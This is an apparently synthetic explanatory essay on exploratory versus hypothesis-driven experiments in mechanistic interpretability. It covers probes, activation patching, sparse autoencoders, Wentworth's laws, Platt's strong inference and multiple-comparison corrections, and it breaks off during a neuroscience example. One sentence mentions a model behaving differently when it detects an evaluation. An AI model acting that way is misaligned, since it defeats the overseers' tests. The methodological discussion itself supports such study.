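# Exploratory and hypothesis-driven experiments in mechanistic interpretability

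## The two designs and the question of which concepts to use

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's internal numbers, so nobody writes down the method the network uses to translate a sentence or recognise a face. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

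A researcher who studies the inside of a neural network has to choose an experimental design. In a hypothesis-driven design, she states one claim in advance and builds the experiment to test whether it is true. (John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, calls an experiment with a single yes/no question a one-bit experiment.) In an exploratory design, she records many properties at once, without first committing to a claim about which of them matters, and looks for structure. The choice depends partly on the resources each design requires and the risk of false findings. Less obviously, it also depends on her ontology, the set of units and variables she uses to describe the network, which may not suit it.

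### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and turns the last list into an output. Each layer is made up of units called neurons. Networks that process language also contain attention heads, which move information from one word position to another. Suppose a small language model, which predicts the next word of a text, receives "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a higher probability than "is". An English speaker gets this right by matching the verb to "keys" and ignoring "cabinet". How does the model do it?

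The activations of a part of the model are the numbers it produces while processing this sentence. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. The obvious candidate for a feature here is whether the subject is singular or plural. If a layer produces 500 numbers, each sentence is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and sentences with plural subjects may lie further along some direction in that space than sentences with singular ones.

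To look for a concept such as grammatical number, the researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. She labels a thousand sentences as singular or plural, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but not that later layers use it. Sharkey and colleagues list this limitation among the field's open problems, noting that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

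Activation patching tests what causes a model's behaviour. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", replaces one attention head's activation with its activation from "The keys to the cabinet", and checks whether the prediction moves from "is" to "are". If it does, that head carries information that affects the verb. By patching one component after another, she may arrive at a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that she claims carries out the behaviour.

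Both methods so far require the researcher to supply a contrast, here singular versus plural, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without one. It is a second, smaller model that learns, without labels, to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. The researcher trains it on the activations from millions of words, then reads the passages on which each feature is active. One feature may be active for plural subjects, another for furniture, and another for something she has no word for.

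### Exploration in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science long treated the experiment as a test of theory. In 1997 two papers argued that this leaves out a kind of experimental work. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, used the term "exploratory experimentation" for what scientists do when they have no theory of a domain or, more fundamentally, no conceptual framework for it. Many of his cases come from early research on electricity and magnetism. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four features in these cases. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically, looks for if-then regularities, often has to revise old concepts or form new ones before she can state those regularities, and tries to reduce the apparatus to what the effect requires.

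The other paper, Richard Burian's *Exploratory Experimentation and the Role of Histochemical Techniques* (1997), concerns the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet. When Brachet began to study nucleic acids in 1927, the orthodox view was that RNA belonged to plants and DNA to animals. Burian, in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, recounts that no theoretical expectation about where the two substances would lie shaped Brachet's early work. Brachet relied instead on technique, and by 1940 he could stain RNA and DNA differently with the help of an enzyme that attacks only RNA. He followed both through the embryos of many organisms. His early results contradicted the plant/animal division, and by 1952 he had strong support for the view that DNA stays in the nucleus, RNA leaves it, and a cell needs plentiful RNA to make much protein. He had not set out to study protein synthesis, and his results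 did not immediately point him to it. RNA fell in the early embryo as DNA rose, so he first concluded, reasonably, that RNA is raw material for DNA.

Brachet explored because he had no theory to test. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, adds a more mundane reason, efficiency, and illustrates it with two studies of yeast. In the early 1980s Lynna Hereford and her collaborators asked how yeast regulates its histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. The Northern blot they used measured one kind of messenger RNA at a time, so they needed a good reason to look at histones, which they had. Biologists using such methods took two decades to find about 100 genes whose activity varies over the cell cycle. In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues used DNA microarrays, which measure virtually all the messenger RNA in the cell at once. They collected some 400,000 measurements and identified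 about 800 such genes.

Franklin calls the blot a narrow instrument and the microarray a wide one. Researchers using a narrow instrument need a hypothesis to tell them where to look, but they depend on it much less with a wide one, since almost any intervention will change something they are measuring. Comparing the two totals somewhat overstates the microarray's advantage, because biologists also understood how the cell regulates the first 100 genes, whereas Spellman's group had a periodic pattern and the beginnings of some hypotheses. Still, Hereford's group had believed that only a small number of genes vary in this way, and testing only the genes that theory suggested was unlikely to correct that belief.

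Interpretability researchers have wider instruments than any biologist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. Even with this access, they need theory as well as observation.

Franklin did not think that even Spellman's group had done that. Its members relied on a theoretical background of general knowledge about cells and genes, and lacked only what she calls local theory, a theory of the particular objects they measured. Colaço (2018), in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, thinks that exploratory experiments can rely on local theory too. His cases come from transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which researchers use magnetic pulses to alter activity in a chosen part of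 the brain. One group predicted that slow pulses to the right frontal lobe would relieve depression by evening out the activity of the two lobes, and tested that prediction. Another applied deep stimulation to the prefrontal cortex of depressed patients under four protocols, with different coils and intensities, and recorded what happened to their symptoms without predicting how they would change. The second group described its experiment as exploratory, but relied throughout on local theory about that region and its link with depression, without which it would have had no reason to stimulate it. Colaço calls such claims auxiliary hypotheses, which are falsifiable and which the experiment depends on but does not test.

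His argument also applies to the sparse autoencoder, even though it may seem the most theory-free of the tools. It builds in a theory of the instrument, that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this is one specific interpretation of features, and that interpretability in general need not commit to it. The choice of stimuli matters too, since a dictionary learned only from English prose can hardly contain a feature for the brackets in computer code. The researcher also has to decide which units to record, and if she takes one layer at a time she may miss a feature that several layers share. The two designs are therefore ends of a range, along which experiments differ in how much the researcher commits to beforehand and which of those commitments she tests. Beauchemin and Staley, writing about searches for new physics at the Large Hadron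 Collider, likewise place the difference in an experiment's context and aims rather than in anything intrinsic to it.

### When the hypothesis is fixed, and on which data

Statisticians use almost the same words for a different distinction. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) collect definitions used in psychology, biology, medicine and other fields. Two criteria recur, one about timing and one about data. Confirmatory research must fix a precise hypothesis and an analysis plan before the study begins, and must test the hypothesis on different data from those that suggested it. Exploratory research can use any data, and its hypothesis may take shape during the study.

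The model that completes "The keys to the cabinet" shows why. Suppose it has 144 attention heads, and the researcher patches each in turn on the same fifty pairs of sentences. If she sets a threshold that an irrelevant head passes by luck one time in twenty, she should expect about seven irrelevant heads to pass. Suppose she then picks the highest-scoring head, announces the hypothesis that it carries grammatical number, and offers the same fifty pairs as evidence. Methodologists call this HARKing, hypothesising after the results are known, and it can happen without any intent to deceive. She can avoid it by writing the claim down and then testing it on new sentences or with a different kind of intervention. Preregistration makes the written claim public, with a time stamp. Rerunning the old sentences would not test the claim, because a deterministic program returns the same numbers, including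 the high scores that some heads got by luck.

An exploratory design can lead to a confirmatory test when the researcher surveys all 144 heads, picks one, and tests it on fresh sentences. Conversely, an experiment on a single head can look hypothesis-driven but confirm nothing, if the hypothesis came from the same fifty pairs used to test it. Lange and colleagues suspect that this confusion is common in their field. They surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and argue that most published studies of statistical methods are exploratory, though some pass for confirmatory.

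Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, object that the statisticians' usage lets any analysis count as exploration if it is labelled that way, even cherry-picking. They remark that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan and reliable equipment. They would keep the word for a systematic search carried out in a state of "conceptual openness", when it is not yet clear how far the existing concepts apply. Requiring a systematic search seems fair for neural networks, because a researcher can often go through every head or every neuron. Conceptual openness is harder to deal with, and more data will not remove it.

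### When no hypothesis on the list is true

Suppose that the model does not track the number of the subject at all. It tracks the number of the first noun in the sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet" the two coincide; in "Behind the cabinets the key" they come apart. A researcher who has thought only about subjects draws up four hypotheses, that the model stores the subject's number in layer 1, 2, 3 or 4, and gives each a probability of one quarter. Whenever a test rules out one hypothesis, H₁ say, the probability of each remaining one rises to

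P(Hⱼ | not H₁) = P(Hⱼ) / (1 − P(H₁)).

If her sentences include enough of the second kind, and she trusts her tests completely, then after three negative results she is certain of the fourth hypothesis, which is also false. Her arithmetic is correct, but her list doesn't include the true hypothesis. She could have been more careful and assigned a probability of one fifth to each of the four layers and one fifth to "none of these". Three negative results would then raise the probability of "none of these" to one half, and a fourth would raise it to one. She would know that her list was wrong, but not what to add to it. This is uncertainty about ontology, because she lacks the variable that the network uses.

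She is worse off with less varied sentences, because her tests come back positive even if the model represents the number of the first noun rather than the number of the subject. A probe for the subject's number does well wherever the subject is also the first noun, and swapping "key" for "keys" in a patching experiment changes the subject's number and the first noun's number together.

The same problem occurs in real networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that rely more on an elephant's hide than its shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Nobody would have listed "fingers" as a candidate variable for fish. They also cite a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. These cases show that a sensible list can miss what a network uses, but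 the reviewers chose striking examples to make a point, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

Researchers are unsure which units of a network to study, as well as which variables. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, while whole layers seem too coarse to work with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers have to posit and then discover. Even with complete access to the weights and activations, researchers still have to decide which features to posit.

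### Roles for components, components for roles

Sharkey and colleagues sort interpretability research by what the researcher starts from. In concept-based interpretability, she starts from a role and looks for the components that fill it. For example, she might train probes to find where the model represents grammatical number. In reverse engineering, she starts from components and looks for their roles. She decomposes the network into parts, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, describes what each part does, and checks the descriptions.

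Concept-based work tends to be hypothesis-driven and reverse engineering tends to be exploratory, but there are exceptions. A researcher can use concept-based methods to explore broadly by training probes for a thousand concepts at every layer, although she will find only concepts she already had. She will miss the grammatical number of the first noun, for example, unless it is among the thousand. A sparse autoencoder might reveal it, provided that its built-in assumptions hold and she recognises the dictionary entry. Reverse engineering can also be hypothesis-driven, as when she tests a single guess about one neuron's role, and its last step is a hypothesis test by any definition.

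When that test fails, Sharkey and colleagues write, researchers must improve either the decomposition or their hypotheses about what the parts do. But they cannot tell which from the failure alone. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906 that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with its auxiliary assumptions. If patching a head leaves the verb unchanged, that head may play no part in agreement, or heads may be the wrong units, or the subject's grammatical number may be the wrong variable.

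Ayonrinde and Jaburi make such tests a condition of mechanistic interpretability, even though the results are difficult to read. They define the field as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, an explanation has to concern the network itself, refer to structures really inside it, trace causes step by step, and be open to disproof by evidence. They also ask for more than behavioural faithfulness, which means yielding the same outputs as the model. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies closely match the model's own at each layer. For example, "find the subject and copy its number" and "find the first noun and copy its number" predict the same verb for many sentences, but only one of them can describe the model's intermediate steps.

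By this standard, even a carefully compiled dictionary of ten thousand features begins to provide an explanation only when the researcher states what some feature does, specifically enough that an intervention could contradict her. The standard doesn't restrict how she arrives at that claim. She may have found the concept "first noun" by reading through the dictionary, or she may have guessed it.

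## When a broad measurement is worth more than a single test

A researcher who guesses that a network tracks the first noun can test the guess with a few dozen sentences. Without a guess, she may have to read through ten thousand dictionary entries to arrive at one. Testing a guess takes far less work, provided that the guess is right or the test shows when it is wrong. Wentworth (2022), in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, argues that experimenters can seldom count on either, and should therefore prefer measurements that capture a lot of information at once.

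### Wentworth's two laws

Wentworth once worked as a data scientist at a startup, where his team ran A/B tests to increase sign-ups. They showed different versions of the sign-up pages to different users and compared how many clicked through. Some changes moved the rate by about 10%. Later, puzzled by the variance in daily sign-ups, he went through the server logs and found that several times a day, when traffic was heavy, the server took seconds to respond. A delay of 300 milliseconds cut click-through by 30%, and delays of seconds cut it by more than 80%. He says in a footnote that he invented these numbers and remembers only that delay mattered far more than anything else the team had seen. The delay also explained some of the largest effects in the earlier tests. For instance, when swapping two screens changed the click-through rate, the team concluded that users cared more about the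 content of one screen than the other, but the swap had put an extra screen ahead of the slow one, which hid the wait.

He generalises this into a First Law of Experiment Design, "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring", and says the large majority of his own experiments fit it. This is one person's recollection, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

He also blames confounders, variables that influence both the supposed cause and the effect, but the startup story doesn't quite fit that explanation. If the team assigned users at random, nothing could have influenced both the version a user saw and whether she clicked, so the new order of screens really did raise click-through. Delay was a mediator, a step on the path from the order to the click, and the team was wrong only about why the change worked. Activation patching leaves a researcher in the same position.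 When she swaps in an activation from "The keys to the cabinet" and the verb changes, she knows that the swap caused the change, because she altered nothing else, but she doesn't know whether the activation carried the number of the subject.

Another of Wentworth's examples does involve a confounder. Biologists measured four behaviours in 17 young poison frogs, found that siblings had similar activity levels, and suggested that genes might partly explain the similarity. Wentworth guessed from the abstract that they had not isolated the effect of genes, and then read the methods. Father frogs of this species carry their tadpoles to small pools in plants, so each family may have grown up in a different environment.

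His case against one-bit experiments follows from the First Law. An experiment to find out which of two diets makes mice lighter, or whether a rat can run a maze by smell alone, yields at most one bit of information. If the result depends on something the experimenter hasn't thought of, she learns almost nothing about her question. She probably saw much more than one bit during the experiment, but she was trained to report a p-value and ignore the rest.

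Wentworth adds a corollary that experimenters who know exactly what they are measuring usually understand the system well enough to have predicted the result, in which case they learn nothing from it. His example is the college physics laboratory, where a student who gets the wrong answer concludes that she has botched the experiment. This is the weakest step in the argument, since a nurse knows what a thermometer measures without knowing the patient's temperature. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, gives a more important counterexample, an experiment that tested one yes/no question, whether certain particle reactions conserve parity (a kind of mirror symmetry). Three physicists thought of the experiment over supper, rearranged equipment they understood, and by four in the morning had evidence that the reactions do not conserve parity, a result that changed physics.

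The Second Law is the remedy: an experimenter who measures enough different things may work out what she is really measuring. Wentworth illustrates it with Richard Feynman's story about a man who wanted rats to enter the third door along from wherever he released them. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had been before. He painted the doors alike, changed the smells with chemicals, and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the laboratory lights, but they still found the door. Finally he discovered that they could tell where they were by the sound of the floor, and he stopped this by setting the corridor in sand.

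This is an odd illustration of the Second Law, because the man in the story ran a series of one-bit experiments, each removing one cue, rather than recording many variables at once. The series worked because he could think of another cue whenever a test failed, and because the rats' behaviour showed unmistakably when he had not yet found the right one.

### What extra variables can identify

Wentworth's theoretical basis for the Second Law is modern work on causality, especially by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Nobody can tell which of two variables causes the other from their correlation alone, but Wentworth says it is sometimes possible with three or more variables.

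Suppose A and B have no direct connection, but each has one with C. There are four ways to draw the arrows:

- If A → C ← B, then A and B are independent, but become dependent among cases with the same value of C.
- If A → C → B, A ← C ← B or A ← C → B, then A and B are dependent, but become independent among cases with the same value of C.

Cars provide an example of the first pattern. A flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated across all cars, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. A researcher who finds this pattern can work out the direction of both arrows from correlations alone. The other three arrangements produce patterns identical to one another, so she would need an intervention, or outside knowledge such as which event came first, to choose between them.

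A researcher who infers even some of the causal arrows between variables from recorded activations must assume that once she fixes a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. She must also assume that no two influences cancel exactly (faithfulness). If an attention head raises the probability of a plural verb by one route and lowers it equally by another, its activation will show no correlation with the verb, even though it affects the verb by both routes. She also has to rule out feedback loops and unrecorded common causes, or use a more cautious method that leaves more of the arrows undecided. Finally, she needs enough data to distinguish a weak dependence from none.

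Measuring extra variables doesn't help separate their effects if they always change together. If every frog family had its own pool, a biologist could record the pool in detail and still not separate its effect from that of the genes. She would have to move some tadpoles between pools. Wentworth writes that the modern work "largely solves" the problem of unknown confounders if scientists measure enough. That is too strong, though in his Second Law itself he claims only that they might succeed.

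Inside a neural network, the direction of the causal arrows is usually clear because earlier layers feed later ones, and a researcher can test whether one activation affects another by changing it. Faithfulness is more fragile there than in most data, since each activation is an exact function of earlier ones. Once she holds a whole layer fixed, the activations computed from it cannot vary, so no correlations remain to examine. Most importantly, Pearl's methods for finding arrows require someone to choose the variables first. If she chooses single neurons and the network represents grammatical number as a direction across hundreds of them, she may get a correct diagram of the wrong variables. Other statistical methods can recover hidden variables from many measured ones, but they also rely on assumptions about how the two are related.

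### How many bits a test can yield

The amount a researcher can learn from one test depends on how likely her list is to contain the answer. Suppose she has four candidate variables, all equally likely, and the true variable is one of them with probability p. Each candidate is then true with probability p/4. If a yes/no test comes back positive with probability q, its result carries on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

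bits. A perfect test of one candidate comes back positive only if that candidate is true, so q = p/4. When the list is certain to contain the truth, p = 1 and the test yields H(0.25) = 0.81 bits. When p = 0.2, it yields H(0.05) = 0.29 bits, because the researcher already expects a negative result and will usually get one.

With p = 1, no experiment can yield more than log₂ 4 = 2 bits about which of the four candidates is true. If the researcher tests the candidates one after another, she needs 2.25 tests on average to identify the right one. An instrument that records a million numbers and settles the question at once therefore saves her only 2.25 tests on average, so it isn't worth using if it takes ten times the resources of one test.

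With p = 0.2, she will need 3.7 tests on average, and four times out of five she will end with "none of these". Suppose there are 64 variables she has not thought of, all equally likely. Finding the right one would take another six bits of information, and testing her four candidates can't provide any of them. A broad measurement could provide all six if the true variable affects the data in a way she can recognise. The broad measurement is therefore worth the extra effort mainly when the true variable may not be among her candidates.

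The discussion so far assumes perfect tests, but the First Law concerns imperfect ones. Let p = 0.2 again, but suppose that whenever the true variable is off the list, the test of a candidate still comes back positive half the time. A test for the subject's number might do this if the network tracks the first noun. A positive result then raises the candidate's probability only from 5% to 11%, and the test yields an average of 0.06 bits about the candidate, even though the result is positive 45% of the time and so almost as uncertain as a coin toss. Wentworth's "approximately zero" is about right for this case, but it would be quite wrong for the same test with p = 1, because the true variable would always be on the list and these false positives could not occur.

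The researcher can estimate p roughly from how often earlier lists in her field contained the answer, and from her own results. If a probe works well on one kind of sentence and fails on another, and she can't explain why, she should lower her estimate. The number of bits also doesn't measure how important the information is. One bit about whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation may matter more than a thousand bits about how it handles commas.

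### The price of breadth

A reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that the more variables an experimenter measures, the more of them will correlate by chance. With 144 attention heads and a threshold of one in twenty, the researcher could expect about seven false positives. If she compares 10,000 neurons on singular and plural sentences at the same threshold, and none of them responds to grammatical number, she should expect 500. If another 100 neurons do respond to it and she detects 80 of them, 500 of her 580 discoveries are false. Neuroscientists demonstrated the danger by scanning a dead salmon and finding apparently active spots in its brain when they used uncorrected statistics.

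The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each neuron must now pass at 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. If a neuron's response to number is just large enough for the researcher to detect it 80% of the time at the ordinary threshold, she would detect it only about 4% of the time at the corrected one with the same sentences. To get back to 80%, she needs nearly four times as many sentences. Needing that much more data might make a clinical trial impractical, but it is a modest requirement for someone who can generate sentences by the thousand, and it lets her test ten thousand neurons instead of one.

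Alternatively, she can split her sample. She searches one half of the sentences however she likes, picks the 20 most promising neurons, writes down what she expects of each, and tests only those 20 on the other half, using a significance threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. She doesn't have to correct for the thousands of comparisons in the first half, because she didn't use the second half to choose the 20. However, she has only half the data for each step, and she will lose any neuron that missed the first cut. The halves must also be independent. If she wrote her sentences by putting different nouns into the same ten templates, a quirk of one template will turn up in both halves and look like a replication.

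Splitting a dataset into one half for exploration and one for confirmation protects a researcher against chance findings, but not against confounders. If the grammatical subject is the first noun in every sentence she wrote, both halves share that flaw, and she needs new sentences in which the subject is not the first noun. A good confirmatory experiment is often narrow because by then the broad measurement has given her a short list of candidates, and she knows which rival explanation she most needs to exclude.

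### Strong inference and hypothesis-driven interventions

Platt, a biophysicist, thought that scientists should spend as much of their time as possible on experiments of that kind. He wanted to explain why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields, and he credited a method he called strong inference. The scientist devises several alternative hypotheses, designs a crucial experiment in which every possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the procedure on the remaining hypotheses. Platt compared this to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at each fork. For example, when James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA is a double helix, biologists could ask whether the two strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled the strands with isotopes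 and showed that they separate.

Platt thought that surveys deserved an honoured place as parts of a chain of inference but too often became ends in themselves, and he listed "The Eternal Surveyor" among the symptoms of a sick science. He also reached the opposite conclusion from Wentworth about complicated subjects. Because biology contains so much detail, he argued, a scientist can easily waste decades on uninformative observations unless she first works out which experiments would be conclusive. He quoted the physicist Leo Szilard telling a conference that there were only about five ways proteins could possibly be synthesised, "not 50", and that a few experiments would distinguish them.

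Szilard's remark is a claim that p is close to one. Platt took the idea of working with several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had stated this condition openly when he wrote that the group of hypotheses must "encompass the subject on all sides". Platt's procedure makes excellent use of such a group but does not produce one. He says that devising the hypotheses takes intellectual invention, and refers the reader elsewhere for how to do it.

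Wentworth and Platt both use Louis Pasteur as an example. Wentworth contrasts him with Edward Jenner, whose controlled trial produced one vaccine, with no other for almost a century, whereas Pasteur watched bacteria under a microscope and produced several vaccines in quick succession. Wentworth thinks scientific progress depends more on new instruments than on individual experiments, and he predicts that interpretability tools are a major bottleneck in machine learning. Platt credits Pasteur's logic. Pasteur bent a flask's neck into an S to test whether bacteria fall in, and plugged it with cotton to test whether air draws them in. He had both the microscope and the logic, so we can't tell from his career which mattered more. Historians have criticised Platt's examples in general. *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, a later assessment of Platt's article, notes its influence in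 fields from ecology to psychology, and also the severe criticism it drew for idealising the sciences Platt favoured and for its weak history and philosophy.

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner make a related case for language models. They ask whether each method could disconfirm a false hypothesis about what a network represents. Probes do badly by that standard. Millière and Buckner adopt the mainstream philosophical account, in which an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. A probe gives evidence only about the first condition.

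Millière and Buckner prefer interventions built around a hypothesis, such as an experiment on subject-verb agreement by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues. In "The keys that the man holds are", the verb "holds" is inside a relative clause and agrees with "man", while "are" is outside it and agrees with "keys". Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether the language model BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb. They trained probes to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside, which gave them a set of directions in activation space. They then pushed the model's representation of the missing verb along those directions, towards either "inside" or "outside", and left the rest of the representation unchanged. Linguistic theory predicts more agreement errors after a push towards "inside" and fewer after a push towards "outside". Millière and Buckner present the experiment as confirmation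 that the model uses the boundary.

This design answers part of Wentworth's complaint. If the pushes merely damaged the representation, we would expect more errors in both directions. Their opposite effects rule out that explanation, which a cruder yes/no experiment would have left open. But Ravfogel and colleagues got the variable from linguistics, which has long studied relative clauses. Nobody could train the probes for a property that no discipline has named. The two philosophers, who recognise this limitation, credit sparse autoencoders with finding features that researchers had not anticipated. They also warn that there is no settled measure of whether such features play any part in the model's computations.

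### Twenty questions with nature

Psychologists had plenty of named variables and tested them one at a time for decades. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, commented on a set of papers that he considered excellent, but wrote that he could not see how they would ever add up. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 oppositions that they used to explain them, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel processing. He compared this kind of science to a game of twenty questions, in which each answer should narrow the possibilities, but wrote that in practice the questions never got settled. Hundreds of papers over 18 years had addressed one question about how people report what they hear in each ear, and *Science* had just published another explanation.

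Newell complained that psychologists designed small experiments to settle small questions, which left their results too loosely connected to build on one another. He also blamed the fact that people can perform the same task by different methods, so a question such as "serial or parallel?" may have different answers for different people. An experimenter who averages over them gets a meaningless result or, worse, a pattern that is true of no one. In the standard example, each person learns an item in a single jump but at a different moment, so the average is a smooth curve even though nobody learned gradually. Averaging can mislead a researcher studying a network in the same way. If one head determines the verb in half the sentences and another head does so in the other half, patching each head and averaging the results will show two heads with half an effect each, exactly as if they worked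 together on every sentence.

In "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win," Allen Newell wanted psychologists to build models complete enough to perform the task under study, to study one complex activity such as chess in all its parts, or to write a single program that could perform many experimental tasks. Each approach would force separate results to fit together. He did not propose simply measuring more.

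Fifty years later, in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) found the situation in the social and behavioural sciences unchanged. For a century researchers have compared groups with individuals working alone. Some find that groups do better because members share information and correct each other's errors, while others find that groups do worse because members loaf or quarrel. Each team tested its own hypothesis and made its own choices about everything the hypothesis left open, such as the task, the time allowed and the payment. Social outcomes have many interacting causes, so researchers can't assume, as physicists often can, that whatever their theory leaves out doesn't matter. When two studies get different results, nobody can tell whether the findings contradict each other or differ because the experiments were set up differently.

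Almaatouq and colleagues propose integrative experiment design, in which researchers list the dimensions along which experiments on a question could differ, such as the kinds of people who take part. Each possible experiment is a point in the space these dimensions define. Researchers run experiments at many points, form theories that predict how results vary across the space, and test those theories at new points.

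*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a standard laboratory game. Players choose how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally, so the group gains if everyone contributes but each player gains by holding back. In some versions, players can pay to punish one another, and the study tested whether this makes the group better off. According to the figures Rand (2026) circulated when *Science* published the study, the team varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with about 7,100 participants. Depending on the features, punishment raised welfare by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%, so a laboratory that tested only one version could have found either benefit or harm. The team then tested what it had learned on fresh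 data, and its models predicted the effect of punishment in new experiments better than human forecasters did. MIT Sloan (2026), where two of the team worked on the study, calls it the first empirical demonstration of integrative design.

The design covers only the features researchers chose to include, so it can't show the effect of one that nobody listed. Even among the listed features, the models have to interpolate, because fourteen features with just two settings each allow 16,384 combinations, of which 360 is about 2%. Andrew, Nassar and Musslick raise a similar objection in their commentary on the proposal. They argue that in many areas scientists are still working out which experiments and theories capture what they want to study, and that integrative design risks being "prematurely exploitative" by hindering the search for new kinds of experiment. In *Replies to commentaries on beyond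 playing 20 questions with nature*, Watts et al. (2024) said that the commentaries as a whole had strengthened their confidence in the approach, though they accepted that how researchers use it matters. The punishment study supports them by showing what a broad design can do where decades of research have supplied the dimensions, but it can't answer the objection for fields where research has not supplied them.

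### What a measurement costs

Cost usually limits how broadly an experiment can measure. Platt noted that particle accelerators were so expensive to run that physicists had to debate every experiment beforehand, and that they built their hypotheses into the electronics that selected which events to photograph. This saved them from examining hundreds of thousands of irrelevant pictures, but they would never see a kind of event that nobody had thought to include.

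Chris Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, explains why people who study artificial networks face fewer such limits. Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, says he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own job is. A neuroscientist can record only some neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can show the animal only so many stimuli before the neurons tire or the animal dies. Olah can record every neuron in a network, without noise, while it processes millions of images, and the neurons are unchanged the next day. He has every connection and its strength, whereas neuroscientists are still struggling to map which neurons connect at all. He can also switch off any neuron or edit a single connection. Researchers elsewhere can study the identical network, so anyone can check a claim about one neuron.

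An artificial network may also have fewer neurons to study than a brain. Image networks often apply the same detector at every position in the picture, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah estimates that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while early vision in the network InceptionV1, generously defined, has about 1,000, few enough for his team to look at each one.

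When recording takes little compute, so do narrow tests. A short loop can patch all 144 heads of a small model, and a researcher who trusts her list can test everything on it in an afternoon. Olah goes beyond such tests for the reason the calculation above suggests. A neuron that seems to detect dog heads might detect only an ear, fur that parts in a certain way, or something unrelated that happens to appear in photographs of dogs. He writes that nobody knows the range of functions a neuron might perform, so he can't write down two or three hypotheses and design an experiment to separate them. Instead he uses feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly alters the image to make the neuron respond more strongly. If the result contains an ear and no head, the neuron probably responds to ears, and if it contains a watermark, Olah learns of a possibility he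 would not have listed. The method also gives causal evidence, because the program added each element to increase the response, with a caveat about the constraints researchers impose to keep the images legible. Others have looked for broad measurements of causal roles, such as input swap graphs, which map the effects of exchanging a component's activation between many pairs of inputs.

These advantages shrink as models grow. Olah was writing about an image network small enough to know neuron by neuron. Millière and Buckner report that researchers at Anthropic expected a systematic search for features in one of its Claude models, using sparse autoencoders, to take more computing power than training the model had. Researchers outside the companies often can't record anything, because the weights of the leading commercial models are secret. Someone also has to read the results, and at one minute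 per feature, a dictionary of a million features would take a person more than eight years of full-time work. Researchers therefore ask other language models to label the features, but Millière and Buckner warn that a label can look sensible on the passages where a feature is most active and still be wrong about the rest. To check the labels by hand, a researcher has to choose a few hundred features to open, which requires some idea of what to look for.

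## Human auditory cortex: finding music selectivity without looking for it

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the human brain has mechanisms dedicated to music, but they can't record every neuron in a brain the way Olah can in an image network. For *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015) recorded how people's auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound, responded to 165 everyday sounds. They then searched the recordings for common patterns, using an algorithm that had no information about what the sounds were. One of the six patterns they found was a response to music that standard methods had mostly missed.

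### Why earlier studies missed it

Norman-Haignere and colleagues used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood flow. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small volumes that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. The researchers name two problems with most such studies, including their own.

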